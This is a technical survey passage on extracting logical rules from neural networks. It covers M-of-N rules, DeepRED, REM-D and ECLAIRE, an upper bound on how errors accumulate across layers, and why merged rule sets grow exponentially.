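The loss is E + βC. E is the one-step error, the share of test examples on which the rule and the unit disagree. C measures the rule's complexity. Written out in full, an M-of-N rule has one premise for each way of choosing M terms from N, and each premise contains M terms. C is the logarithm of the total number of terms, scaled so that the most complex possible rule scores 1. The parameter β is the weight given to complexity. At β = 0 the search minimises only error, and a large β makes it choose a very simple rule.

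Odense works through one unit in the first layer of a convolutional network, a type of image classifier in which each early unit sees only a small patch of the image. The network had learned to recognise items of clothing in the Fashion-MNIST dataset, and the unit received 25 pixels. As β rose, the search returned these rules:

| Rule | Terms when written out | Complexity | One-step error |
|---|---|---|---|
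| 3-of-6 | 60 | 0.227 | 6.1% |
| 2-of-4 | 12 | 0.138 | 7.7% |
| 2-of-3 | 6 | 0.099 | 10.0% |
| 1-of-1 | 1 | 0 | 33.0% |

Imbalance does not explain the 6.1%. "Always true" and "always false" also have zero complexity, so the search would have chosen either of them over the 1-of-1 rule if its error had been below 33%. The condition must therefore have been true on at least 33% of the examples and false on at least 33%.

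Odense and d'Avila Garcez tested whether a different kind of rule would do better by comparing their M-of-N search with CORELS, a slower algorithm that finds a provably optimal list of rules for given limits on complexity. On a small network that rates used cars, CORELS's rules for the first hidden layer agreed with the units on 93.4% of examples, against 90.3% for M-of-N rules of similar complexity. For the second layer, the figures were 99.05% and 98.4%. The M-of-N rules were therefore less accurate by up to about three percentage points, but even the optimal list was wrong about the first layer on 6.6% of examples. CORELS ran out of memory on a DNA-sequence network with a single hidden layer, so they did not make this comparison on larger networks.

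The main experiment used three networks that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Each had two convolutional layers with 16 and 8 filters, a third layer of 128 units, and an output layer. One used rectified linear units in its convolutional layers, and another used tanh, an S-shaped function like the sigmoid. Odense and d'Avila Garcez trained the first three layers of the remaining network as an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input without labels, and then trained the output layer separately. They tested the rules on 5,000 images.

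At medium complexity, rules for hidden features were wrong on 6.1% of examples in the autoencoder and 6.6% in the tanh network. With simpler rules, the errors rose to 9.6% and 8.4%. Rules for the tanh network could be much simpler than those for the rectified linear network with little increase in error. In both of these networks, the third layer was the hardest to describe. The researchers suspected that it had many inputs that were each too weak to be included in a rule but together had a large effect, much like the tilted boundary in many dimensions.

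Only the output layer had rules that were both simple and accurate, and only in the two networks trained in the ordinary way. The text gives its average error as 0.013%, which is probably the fraction 0.013 with a stray percent sign, since the results table shows 98.7% agreement. For the autoencoder network, no rule of any complexity described the output layer accurately, although the paper's abstract suggests otherwise. Two further networks, one for Fashion-MNIST and one for the Olivetti collection of faces, confirmed the good result for output layers:

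| Dataset | Agreement, β = 0 | Complexity, β = 0 | Agreement, β = 0.1 | Complexity, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olivetti faces | 100% | 0.03 | 99.9% | 0.024 |
| MNIST | 99.6% | 0.7 | 98.7% | 0.06 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.3% | 0.28 | 98.8% | 0.06 |

These percentages are high partly because each output unit stands for one class among many. If a unit's threshold separates its class from the rest, a rule that always answers "false" is right about 90% of the time for the ten classes of MNIST and 97.5% of the time for the 40 people in the Olivetti set. The simpler MNIST rules still avoid about 87% of the errors that this rule would make, so the output layer is easy to describe.

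For the hidden layers, Odense and d'Avila Garcez found limits on accuracy that more complex rules could not overcome. One likely reason is that their method allows each input only one threshold. Applied to x₁ + x₂ > 1, it would split both inputs at 0.5, and every M-of-N rule built from those two terms is wrong on at least 25% of inputs. Odense's thesis calls the loss from turning continuous values into a few discrete ones compression error. It distinguishes this from complexity error, which comes from requiring short rules, and structural error, which comes from an algorithm that searches too few rules or searches them badly. A decision tree can reduce compression error by using several thresholds on the same input, but this produces more rules.

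The results are a concern for DeepRED and REM-D, which have to rewrite every hidden layer between the output and the input. Even if rules for the output layer are easy to extract, each hidden unit they mention needs a substitute, and the hidden layers are harder to describe. Odense decided against chaining M-of-N rules from layer to layer, reasoning that the chain could be no better than its least accurate layer. Trees might still succeed, since the experiments did not test them on hidden layers. They also would not have to describe a whole layer, because some output rules in these networks needed only 3 of 128 units and the rest would need no substitutes.

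### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The four recent papers below test how well logical descriptions fit single units, but none reports the one-step error of threshold rules about raw inputs.

Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, changes the logic instead of adding rules. In Łukasiewicz logic, truth values range from 0 to 1, and "x AND y" has the value max(0, x + y − 1). This is above zero exactly when x + y > 1, so a single conjunction captures the diagonal that threshold rules can only approximate. Leandro trained small networks whose weights had to settle at −1, 0 or 1, and tested whether each unit computed an exact formula. Although the networks were built to contain exact formulas, Leandro found only one that was fully exact across six datasets, with ten runs for each of three training methods. It was for an artificial puzzle called MONK-3. The count may be slightly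 low, since every unit in a heart disease formula printed in the paper also passes the test.

A description may also be poor because the search missed a better one. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) studied formulas such as "(cat OR car) AND white", which describe where in an image a unit responds strongly. Earlier work had found such formulas with beam search, which keeps only a few promising candidates at each step. When the labelled concepts overlapped, 10–40% of those formulas were not the best available. The score used in this research also works for conditions that are rarely true. It divides the area where formula and unit are both active by the area where at least one is. Researchers commonly count a unit as active only for its top 0.5% of activations, so the formula "always false" would have a one-step error of only 0.5%, but it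 would score zero.

How well rules fit also varies between layers in language models. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) used rules such as "'If' appears earlier and the current word is 'then'" to describe features in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Features are directions in a layer's activations that a second network picks out. About 100 rules described most features well, but the fit was worse in higher layers. The test was easier than measuring one-step error because, for each feature, it used only the 100 passages that activated it most and 100 that did not activate it at all. This leaves out the borderline cases, where a staircase makes all its mistakes.

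The closest recent work to CRED and DeepRED is *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a method that finds rules about hidden units and then rewrites each condition separately in terms of the input. They applied it to DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million parameters, which they used to sort tweets into four emotions. Rules about units in the last layer were 80.58% accurate, compared with 80.59% for the model itself. For the class "sadness", they then replaced the conditions with keywords and their positions in the sentence. The keywords reached an F1 score of 0.499, where 1 would mean finding every sad tweet and no others. A standard dictionary of emotion words scored 0.297. The rules' accuracy and the keywords' F1 score are not directly comparable, since the first covers four classes and the second covers one, but they suggest that most of the loss came from rewriting the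 conditions as words.

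## How the errors combine across layers

The one-step error is the error of a single tree given the network's true activations. The finished rules stack many trees, and only the lowest trees receive exact values, because only they test the inputs. How often the stack disagrees with the network depends on how many trees there are, which inputs they get wrong, and whether a mistake near the bottom changes the predicted class.

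### An upper bound on the total error

The bound below follows from the way CRED and DeepRED merge rules, though it does not come from the rule-extraction papers. It assumes that every substitute is a plain decision tree, with no later pruning of its rules and no voting between them. It also assumes that there are two classes, and that an input gets class 1 if it satisfies a rule for class 1 and class 2 otherwise.

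This example uses the network with units c and d in its first hidden layer and a and b in its second, and an input on which every tree would be right if it received the true activations.

1. The lowest trees test x₁ and x₂, which are exact. They therefore decide correctly whether c > 0.7, whether d > 0.4, and so on.
2. The trees for a > 0.5 and b ≤ 0.6 only test conditions on c and d. Those conditions now have the same truth values as they would with the true activations, so each tree follows the same path and reaches the right answer.
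3. The top tree only tests conditions on a and b. These are also right, so it predicts the network's class.

The same argument works for any number of layers. The merged rules can therefore disagree with the network only on inputs where at least one tree is wrong when given the true activations. The share of such inputs is at most the sum of the shares for the individual trees:

total error ≤ e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T

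Here T is the number of distinct trees, including the top one, and eᵢ is the one-step error of tree i. The total error is 100% minus the fidelity. Each tree counts once, no matter how many rules use its term.

Suppose each tree has an error of 2% and describes its condition with a single premise of three terms. With two hidden layers, the top tree needs three trees for its terms, and each of those needs three more. That makes 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 trees and a bound of 26%. If the three middle trees all use the same three terms about the first hidden layer, there are only 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 trees, and the bound is 14%. Depth makes the difference much larger:

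| Hidden layers | Trees, no shared terms | Bound | Trees, three distinct terms per layer | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8% | 4 | 8% |
| 2 | 13 | 26% | 7 | 14% |
| 3 | 40 | 80% | 10 | 20% |
| 5 | 364 | over 100% | 16 | 32% |

The bound grows in proportion to depth if terms are shared, and exponentially if they are not. Terms are shared only when both the unit and the threshold match. A tree for c > 0.70 can't be reused for c > 0.72, so even a layer with few units can require many trees.

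An error of 2% may also be optimistic. Odense and d'Avila Garcez found errors of about 6% for M-of-N rules of medium complexity that describe hidden features. If each of the seven substitutes had an error of 6%, the bound would rise to 42%, close to the 50% error of a coin toss.

REM-D does not satisfy the assumptions, because C5.0's rules can overlap. Suppose an input satisfies one rule that concludes "a > 0.5 is true" and two equally weighted rules that conclude it is false. C5.0's vote gives "false", which may well be correct. But REM-D substitutes only the rules that conclude "true", so the merged rules treat the condition as true. For REM-D, the one-step error would have to be the error of those rules alone, without the vote. The final vote between classes can also add mistakes, even on inputs where every condition is right.

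### Why the actual error is usually smaller

The total error reaches the bound only if no two trees are wrong on the same input and every mistake changes the class. Many mistakes don't change the class. In a premise joined by AND, an error in one term can change the prediction only where all the other terms hold. For example, the intermediate rule "IF a > 0.5 AND b ≤ 0.6 THEN class 1" has a false premise for an input with a = 0.58 and b = 0.74, because the second term is false. If the substitute for a > 0.5 is wrongly false on that input, the prediction stays the same. The same mistake on an input with a = 0.62 and b = 0.48 changes the class.

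This masking can be strong. In the earlier example of 13 trees with errors of 2%, we can suppose that all truth values and mistakes are independent, that each middle term holds on half of the inputs, and that each of the nine lowest terms holds on 79%. Three of the lowest terms then hold together on about half of the inputs.

- A mistake in a lowest term matters when its two partners hold, which is on 63% of inputs. Three such terms add about 3 × 2% × 0.63 = 3.8% to a middle tree's own 2%, for a total of 5.8%.
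- A mistake in a middle term matters on only a quarter of inputs. The three middle terms add about 3 × 5.8% × 0.25, or a little over 4%, to the top tree's own 2%.

The total error is roughly 6%, compared with a bound of 26%. However, class 1 now covers only an eighth of the inputs, so a rule set that never predicted class 1 would be wrong on just 12.5% of inputs. Masking is strongest when premises rarely hold, and a low total error is then least informative about the quality of the rules.

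Errors can also fall on the same inputs. If c and d have similar weights, their boundaries lie close together, so staircase rules for both will tend to be wrong in the same narrow band. Two trees that are each wrong on the same 2% of inputs together contribute 2% rather than 4%.

Finally, two mistakes can cancel. Suppose a premise requires both a > 0.5 and b ≤ 0.6, and only the second condition is true. If the substitutes get both conditions wrong, the premise is still false. Mistakes can also cancel between layers, when a tree that would have been wrong about a > 0.5 receives a wrong value for c and happens to give the right answer. The final prediction is then correct despite the errors, so high fidelity doesn't guarantee that the intermediate conditions were described well.

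### Why the error is hard to control

The trees are trained on true activations but applied to approximated ones. Suppose c > 0.7 and d > 0.4 are true on exactly the same training examples. Either condition predicts a > 0.5 equally well, so the tree-growing algorithm may pick c. One layer down, the best available substitute for c > 0.7 may be wrong on 10% of inputs, while the one for d > 0.4 would have been wrong on 1%. A top-down algorithm can't take this difference into account, because it chooses between c and d before it finds their substitutes.

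If a tree uses both conditions, it can also receive combinations that never occurred in training. With the true activations, c > 0.7 and d > 0.4 always agreed, but their substitutes will sometimes disagree. The input then reaches a leaf whose label came from other examples. The bound still holds, because at least one of the lower trees was wrong on that input, but the upper tree's one-step error doesn't show how accurate it is in such cases.

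Separately grown trees can even contradict each other about a single unit. Let h = σ(4(x₁ + x₂ − 1)), with x₁ and x₂ spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then h > 0.5 when x₁ + x₂ > 1, and h > 0.3 when x₁ + x₂ exceeds about 0.79. The two inputs matter equally, so if each tree may make only one split, chance features of the training sample decide which input it uses. Suppose the substitutes are:

- h > 0.5 becomes x₂ > 0.5 (wrong on 25% of inputs)
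- h > 0.3 becomes x₁ > 0.29 (wrong on 23% of inputs)

For x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.9, the true activation h is about 0.6. The first tree correctly classifies h as above 0.5, but the second wrongly classifies it as not above 0.3. The trees contradict each other in this way on 14.5% of inputs. Deeper trees would do so less often, but their staircase-shaped boundaries can still cross, especially when the thresholds are close together.

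Rules from a decision tree have the useful property of being mutually exclusive, but substitution can make them contradict each other. If an upper tree yields "IF h > 0.5 THEN class 1" and "IF h ≤ 0.3 THEN class 2", no activation can satisfy both rules. But when the conditions on h are replaced with conditions on the inputs, the input above satisfies both.

DeepRED's cleaning can help or hurt in these cases, because Zilke and colleagues apply it while the rules may still mention hidden units. It deletes a premise that requires both h > 0.5 and h ≤ 0.3, which helps because the substitutes for both terms could have been true at once. It also drops h ≤ 0.5 as redundant from a premise that requires both h ≤ 0.5 and h ≤ 0.3. This is correct for every possible activation, but in the example the substitute for h ≤ 0.5 would have been false and would have stopped the rule from applying.

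A single tree that predicts which of three ranges h falls in (up to 0.3, between 0.3 and 0.5, or above 0.5) would avoid the contradiction, because every input reaches exactly one leaf.

Fitting each tree to its own term instead of the final prediction also gives errors the same weight whether or not they affect that prediction. Suppose a > 0.5 holds on 10% of inputs, and b ≤ 0.6 matters to the rule for class 1 only on those inputs. A tree for b ≤ 0.6 that is wrong on 3% of all inputs might make all its mistakes where a ≤ 0.5, which would not affect this rule. Another tree with the same error might make them all where a > 0.5, and would then be wrong on 30% of the inputs where its answer matters.

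### What the papers claim about depth

Thrun warned in 1995, before deep rule extraction existed, that "approximate rule extraction methods can suffer from cumulative errors". Zilke's thesis quotes this warning in discussing networks with several hidden layers, and adds that the resulting rules might be low-quality. Zilke links the problem to the stopping rules in C4.5, which make every description of a unit approximate.

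Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues predicted that ECLAIRE would outperform DeepRED and REM-D partly because it avoids "nesting multiple sequential approximations". They tested this on an XOR task with a network of three hidden layers, where ECLAIRE's fidelity was 91.4% and REM-D's was 88.2%. But ECLAIRE used a minimum split size of 2 and REM-D used 33, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from nesting and how much from REM-D's coarser trees.

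Hemker and colleagues write that the error of a substitution "propagates down the layers" when an algorithm applies the same method recursively. That direction is correct for extraction, which starts at the output. When the finished rules classify an input, errors travel the other way, from the conditions on the inputs up to the class. Hemker and colleagues also count ECLAIRE among the recursive methods, although it rewrites each hidden layer's rules directly in terms of the inputs.

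The ECLAIRE and CGX papers both cite error accumulation as a reason for a new design, but they compare the finished rule sets and don't measure the error after each step.

### Fidelity in deeper networks

The ECLAIRE paper contains an indirect test of whether errors accumulate across layers. It compares REM-D with PedC5.0, which trains C5.0 on the inputs with the network's predictions as labels. PedC5.0 makes one approximation however deep the network is, so if errors accumulate, REM-D should fall further behind it as the number of hidden layers increases.

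| Task | Hidden layers | REM-D fidelity | PedC5.0 fidelity | μ for REM-D | μ for PedC5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER-positive or ER-negative | 2 | 92.3% | 93.0% | 5 | 2 |
| Ductal or lobular | 2 | 89.4% | 89.3% | 5 | 5 |
| Letters | 2 | 4.0% | 60.3% | 30% of examples | 5 |
| MAGIC | 3 | 81.1% | 85.4% | 700 | 15 |
| XOR | 3 | 88.2% | 53.0% | 33 | 2 |
| MiniBooNE | 5 | 87.3% | 94.1% | 2.5% of examples | 15 |

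MAGIC and MiniBooNE are particle physics datasets. MAGIC has 19,020 examples, and the task is to tell gamma rays from background radiation. MiniBooNE has 130,065 examples, and the task is to tell electron neutrinos from other events. Letters has 20,000 examples and 26 classes.

Except on Letters and XOR, the results are consistent with errors accumulating across layers. With two hidden layers, REM-D and PedC5.0 differ by only 0.7 and 0.1 percentage points, less than the variation between test groups. REM-D is 4.3 points behind with three layers and 6.8 points behind with five. On MiniBooNE, it disagrees with the network on 12.7% of inputs, more than twice PedC5.0's 5.9%. DeepRED, tested in the same comparison with C5.0 in place of C4.5, shows similar gaps of 4.4 points with three layers and 7.7 with five.

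These four tasks are weak evidence about depth, however. Each deeper network was trained on a different and larger dataset, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding layers. REM-D also needed far coarser trees on those datasets, because most finer settings exceeded the six-hour limit. Its minimum split size (μ) was nearly 50 times PedC5.0's on MAGIC and roughly 200 times on MiniBooNE. A single coarse tree grown directly from the inputs would probably have lost fidelity too, but Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tried PedC5.0 on these datasets only with μ between 5 and 50. The two breast cancer tasks, where the settings were similar, showed no clear gap.

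A smaller problem is that the researchers chose each method's μ by its performance on the test data, which makes all the figures somewhat optimistic. This is unlikely to explain the gaps on the physics datasets, because the researchers tried at least as many settings for REM-D as for PedC5.0.

Letters is an exception to the pattern because it has the largest gap, yet its network has only two hidden layers. REM-D's fidelity of 4% is no better than random guessing among 26 letters. Its trees could not split any node with fewer than 30% of the examples, which limits their ability to separate 26 classes. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues repeated the experiment with CART, another tree-growing algorithm. Fidelity rose to 85.2% for the rules learned from the network's outputs, but only to 11.1% for REM-D, whose trees still could not split nodes with fewer than 10% of the examples.

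XOR is an exception in the other direction. On a network with three hidden layers, REM-D far outperformed PedC5.0, which found no rules. DeepRED achieved perfect fidelity on a hand-built XOR network with five hidden layers. This is consistent with the bound, which is zero at any depth if no tree makes a mistake.

### Measuring accumulation within one network

A better test would keep the network and the trees fixed and vary only the number of substitutions. DeepRED and REM-D already produce a rule set for each layer that predicts the class from that layer's activations. Applying each rule set to the true activations of its layer would show how much each substitution reduces fidelity.

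Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, made a similar measurement on a small four-layer language model, using substitutes other than rules. They replaced each layer's MLP, a block of hidden units, with a transcoder, a simpler network that computes the block's output from a small number of active features. They then measured the increase in the model's loss, which shows how badly it predicts the next piece of text. The original model's loss was 2.71. When the transcoders were trained one layer at a time, replacing a single MLP raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 on average, and replacing all four raised it by 0.56 to 0.99. That is about four to five times as much, so the increases roughly added up and may have compounded a little. The mismatch between training and use had a far larger effect on another set of transcoders, which were trained together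 but each received the original model's activations. They raised the loss by as little as 0.18 when given those activations, but by 2.9 to 3.5 when each received the output of the earlier substitutes. Training them on one another's output reduced the increase to as little as 0.32. However, those transcoders did badly when given the original activations, because they had learned to correct for each other's errors and no longer described the individual layers. Rule extraction might face the same choice if it grew each tree on approximated values.

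### When more data lowered DeepRED's fidelity

Zilke and colleagues expected DeepRED to produce more accurate rules from more examples. They ran it with 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the training data and compared it with C4.5 trained on the network's outputs. Going from 10% to 25% helped, but beyond that DeepRED's fidelity often fell on two datasets, while C4.5 more often benefited from the extra data. They left the cause to future research.

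The letter dataset was a two-class version of the letter recognition task with 1,239 training examples. The artif-II dataset was artificial and had 3,348 training examples, with classes defined by short rules about four of the five inputs, such as "IF x₅ > 0.8 THEN class 1". The network for each dataset had two hidden layers. On XOR, by contrast, more data clearly improved DeepRED's rules, because its trees need training examples with particular combinations of values.

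The stopping rule is an obvious possible cause, though it would explain a plateau better than a fall. DeepRED sets the minimum split size as a share of the available examples, so at the 2% setting a tree grown on a tenth of artif-II could split a node with 7 examples, while one grown on the whole dataset needed 67. More data therefore did not allow finer trees at that setting. However, C4.5 had the same restriction, which also counts against this explanation.

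The error bound suggests another explanation. With more examples, C4.5 may find additional thresholds on the hidden units that improve the upper trees, but each new threshold needs its own tree one layer down. If an extra split reduces the top tree's error from 2% to 1% but requires a new lower tree with an error of 2%, the bound rises by one point. Rules learned directly from the inputs don't need lower trees, so they avoid this added error. This is consistent with the difference between the two methods, but it remains a conjecture. Testing it would require the number of distinct trees and their one-step errors at each data size.

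The fall may also be partly an artefact of which runs were compared. DeepRED ran out of memory in 13 of 36 runs on artif-II and 10 of 36 on letter. If large datasets caused more of these failures at the finer settings, the surviving runs with the most data would mostly have used coarser trees or fewer inputs. Zilke and colleagues also left out runs with fidelity below 77%, which could make the small samples look better if their results varied more. The letter test set had only 438 examples, so at a fidelity of around 90%, a change of one or two points could easily be chance.

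## Why rule sets grow, and how growth adds error

DeepRED often ran out of memory because merging multiplies rules. Suppose a premise has two terms, and the trees one layer down supply N₁ alternatives for the first and N₂ for the second. Merging pairs each alternative for the first term with each alternative for the second, so one rule becomes N₁ × N₂ rules. Merging with the next layer multiplies the rules again, and by then each premise has more terms.

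### Three terms and two hidden layers

Suppose a network has two hidden layers, and a single intermediate rule has three terms about the second layer. Suppose also that each term in either layer can be replaced by either of two premises, each with three terms.

1. The first substitution produces 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules about the first hidden layer. Each joins three premises of three terms, so it has nine terms.
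2. The second substitution expands each of those rules into 2⁹ = 512 combinations. That makes 8 × 512 = 4,096 rules about the inputs, with 27 terms each.

A third hidden layer would raise the total to 2³⁹, or about 550 billion. In general, if each term can be replaced by any of z alternatives, each with y terms, then k rounds of substitution turn one rule with y terms into z^(y + y² + … + yᵏ) rules before any cleaning.

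The 4,096 rules contain no more information than the trees they come from. Without merging, the same trees give one rule about the second hidden layer, 6 about the first and 36 about the inputs, or 43 in all. Trieu and Son keep their rules in this chained form, which stops the number of rules from multiplying but leaves hidden units in the explanation.

Cleaning the rules by deleting redundant terms reduces the number of combinations. Suppose the first hidden layer has only three units, c, d and e. A premise needs at most one lower and one upper limit per unit, so nine terms shrink to six or fewer. Each rule then expands into at most 64 combinations instead of 512.

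Deleting contradictory rules removes them before they multiply. Suppose each of the three trees splits on c and has one "true" leaf on each side. If all three split at 0.5, only two of the eight combinations of leaves are possible, one with c ≤ 0.5 throughout and one with c > 0.5 throughout. The final total falls from 4,096 to at most 2 × 64 = 128.

Separately grown trees seldom choose the same threshold, though. If they split c at 0.48, 0.50 and 0.53, four combinations remain possible. Two of these apply only when c lies between 0.48 and 0.50 or between 0.50 and 0.53. DeepRED keeps such rules because they are logically possible, even if no training example satisfies them, and they add to the number of combinations at the next layer like any other rule.

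Zilke describes one run on MNIST in which DeepRED extracted 275,104 rules from about 1,200 training examples. For every rule to apply to at least one example, each example would have to satisfy 228 rules on average. Rules merged from plain trees overlap little, so most of the 275,104 probably applied to no training example. The program could not finish calculating the rules' fidelity within its 24-hour limit.

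Some growth is unavoidable. The XOR function that Zilke and colleagues tested has eight binary inputs, and any exact description of it in ordinary IF-THEN rules needs 128 rules of eight terms each, for a total of 1,024 terms. DeepRED's most accurate rule set for the network trained on this function had exactly 1,024 terms.

### Exponential running time

Shams and colleagues worked out the worst case for REM-D. A tree grown on n examples has at most n − 1 splits, and each split can create a term that needs its own tree one layer down. A network with k hidden layers can therefore require up to 1 + (n − 1) + … + (n − 1)ᵏ trees per class. During merging, a rule with y terms and z alternatives per term expands into zʸ rules. They conclude that running time grows exponentially with the number of layers and the number of terms in a rule.

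The count of trees is too high because it ignores the duplicates that REM-D removes. A unit has at most n different activations on n training examples, so at most n − 1 thresholds can split those examples differently. A layer of 16 units therefore needs at most 16(n − 1) different trees, however many rules use those units. Each extra layer adds to the number of trees rather than multiplying it. The expansion during merging has no comparable limit, and DeepRED ran out of memory at that step.

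### How often DeepRED finished

Zilke and colleagues allowed each run 10,000 megabytes of memory and 24 hours. They varied the stopping rules, the share of the training data used, and the amount of input pruning, which removes features the network hardly needs.

| Dataset | Inputs | Full training set | Hidden layers | Runs | Finished | Out of memory | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
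| artif-I | 5 | 20,000 | 2 | 36 | 11 | 24 | 1 |
| artif-II | 5 | 3,348 | 2 | 36 | 23 | 13 | 0 |
| Letter | 16 | 1,239 | 2 | 36 | 26 | 10 | 0 |
| MNIST | 784 | 12,056 | 2 | 21 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| XOR | 8 | 150 | 5 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 141 | 76 | 54 | 11 |

All 54 memory failures happened during merging, usually in the first merge. Most of the runs that exceeded the time limit were still growing trees on large training sets.

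The deepest network, a hand-built one for XOR, was the only one that never caused a failure, so depth alone does not determine whether DeepRED finishes. That network consists of small on-off functions, and its units needed few thresholds. The artif-I and artif-II networks had the same layer sizes and number of inputs, yet DeepRED failed about twice as often on artif-I. That dataset has six times as many examples, and its classes depend on comparisons such as x₃ > x₄, which a tree can only approximate with a staircase-shaped boundary. Either difference could produce bigger trees and so more alternatives to merge.

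Rule sets grow because the numbers of alternatives for each term multiply, and extra inputs matter only if the trees use them. Geng and colleagues instead attribute the poor scaling of DeepRED and its successors to a search space that grows exponentially with the number of attributes. That explanation fits MNIST but not artif-I, which has only five inputs, and REM-D extracted rules from networks with a thousand genes as inputs in about two minutes.

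All four successful MNIST runs used input pruning, and none used the finest trees. Their results included a single rule with one term, at 87% fidelity, and a rule set with 120,426 terms, at 94%. The task didn't require the larger rule set, since C4.5 trained on the network's outputs also reached about 94% with eight terms, according to Zilke.

### Rule sets that vary a hundredfold

REM-D can still produce very large rule sets despite its earlier cleanup. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues ran it and a C5.0 version of DeepRED on six tasks, using five train-test splits of the data for each.

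| Task | REM-D: average rules | Standard deviation | DeepRED: average rules | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 3,337 | 6,281 | 9,150 | 16,010 |
| ER-positive or ER-negative | 1,573 | 2,936 | 4,141 | 8,023 |
| Ductal or lobular | 71 | 50 | 599 | 355 |
| MAGIC | 3,617 | 6,748 | 5,143 | 9,799 |
| MiniBooNE | 1,183 | 1,417 | 263 | 298 |
| Letters | 13,144 | 10,369 | 16,203 | 11,208 |

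The XOR task here, which differs from DeepRED's, has ten numerical features. The class depends only on whether each of the first two is above 0.5, so four short rules describe it exactly. The network had learned the task with 96.6% accuracy, so a rule set faithful to the network might need somewhat more than four rules, but far fewer than 3,337. Many of REM-D's premises tested the eight irrelevant features.

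The standard deviation can be almost twice the average only if one of the five runs produced far more rules than the others. For REM-D on XOR, the largest rule set must have had more than 12,700 rules, while the other four averaged fewer than 1,000.

### Unstable trees or less interpretable networks?

Shams and colleagues had already noticed a wide spread in their breast cancer results. They suggested that networks of similar accuracy can differ greatly in how interpretable they are, and that the more interpretable ones yield fewer rules.

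Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues blame the trees instead. A small change in the training examples can alter a tree considerably, so two samples may give very different substitutes for the same term. Merging then multiplies the differences. If each term in a three-term premise has two alternatives in one run and four in another, the premise expands into 8 rules in the first and 64 in the second.

The separate results for each division of the patients, published by Shams and colleagues, allow a partial check:

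| Task | Network's accuracy | Rules | Terms per rule | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ductal or lobular | 90.6% | 6 | 1.8 | 89.1% |
| Ductal or lobular | 90.8% | 18 | 2.4 | 92.9% |
| Ductal or lobular | 87.0% | 137 | 7.7 | 86.1% |
| Ductal or lobular | 90.3% | 155 | 4.3 | 90.3% |
| Ductal or lobular | 82.5% | 240 | 6.6 | 83.7% |
| ER-positive or ER-negative | 95.7% | 14 | 2.9 | 91.9% |
| ER-positive or ER-negative | 97.0% | 17 | 3.0 | 88.4% |
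| ER-positive or ER-negative | 95.5% | 103 | 5.1 | 95.2% |
| ER-positive or ER-negative | 95.0% | 178 | 5.1 | 93.2% |
| ER-positive or ER-negative | 95.5% | 182 | 5.4 | 94.4% |

Networks of nearly equal accuracy produced rule sets of very different sizes, as both explanations predict. REM-D extracted 155, 6 and 18 rules from three ductal-lobular networks that were all between 90.3% and 90.8% accurate.

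A small rule set may mean that the network is easy to describe, or that the trees missed part of what it learned. If the network is easy to describe, the rules should match it well. On the ductal-lobular task, the two smallest rule sets had an average fidelity of 91.0%, compared with 86.7% for the other three. The pattern reversed on the ER task, where the two smallest averaged 90.2% and the others 94.3%. Those two small rule sets came from the most accurate networks, so the trees had probably missed part of what the networks had learned. This is evidence against the idea that small rule sets indicate interpretable networks, although it comes from only ten runs.

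Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues rely mainly on a comparison with ECLAIRE, whose premise-wise substitution adds rules instead of multiplying them. On XOR, ECLAIRE averaged 87 rules with a standard deviation of 16. This is good evidence that multiplication amplifies the spread in rule counts, but it doesn't show where the initial differences come from, because avoiding multiplication would also reduce the effect of real differences between networks.

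The two papers also report very different rule counts for the same task. Both applied REM-D to ER networks with the same layer sizes and report results for a minimum split size of 5. Shams and colleagues obtained 99 rules on average and never more than 182. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues obtained 1,573 on average, and their standard deviation implies at least one rule set with more than 5,900. Fidelity was almost the same, so the extra rules brought no benefit. The second group trained its networks for 150 passes through the data and the first for 50, so this comparison cannot separate the two explanations either.

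Separating the two causes would take two experiments. One would extract rules repeatedly from a single network, using a different sample of examples each time. The other would keep the examples fixed and retrain the network from different starting weights. Neither paper reports such a test. Hemker and colleagues also hold that tree-growing is unstable and can yield different explanations of the same network. This instability, amplified by merging, seems more likely to be the main cause, but differences between networks may contribute.

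### Coarser trees and larger errors

Raising the minimum split size, μ, is the usual way to keep the rules manageable. When μ was low, some of the runs by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues exceeded the six-hour limit during extraction, and others exceeded it because the rule sets were so large that applying them to the test examples took too long.

On XOR, with about 800 training examples, neither REM-D nor DeepRED finished running when μ was below 25. The researchers had to start at similarly high values of μ on the larger datasets. The last column below uses the earlier staircase estimate for two inputs, which gives a one-step error of at least about μ/(4N) for N training examples.

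| Task | Smallest μ tried for REM-D and DeepRED | Share of training examples | Minimum staircase error |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 25 | 3.1% | 0.8% |
| MAGIC | 500 | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| MiniBooNE | 2% of examples | 2% | 0.5% |
| Letters | 25% of examples | 25% | 6.3% |

For comparison, μ = 2 on XOR would allow a staircase error as low as 0.06%. The figures in the table are also optimistic for most hidden units, because these depend on more than two inputs. Each figure applies to a single tree, while the merged rules depend on many trees.

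A coarser tree has one advantage: it uses fewer thresholds, so fewer trees are needed in the layer below. Suppose an upper tree approximates a diagonal boundary between units c and d with n steps. It needs n − 1 thresholds on c and n on d, and so 2n − 1 lower trees. If each of those has an error of 1%, the bound on the total error is 1/(4n) + (2n − 1) × 1%:

| Steps | Upper tree's error | Lower trees | Bound on total error |
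|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 1 | 26% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 3 | 15.5% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 7 | 13.3% |
| 10 | 2.5% | 19 | 21.5% |

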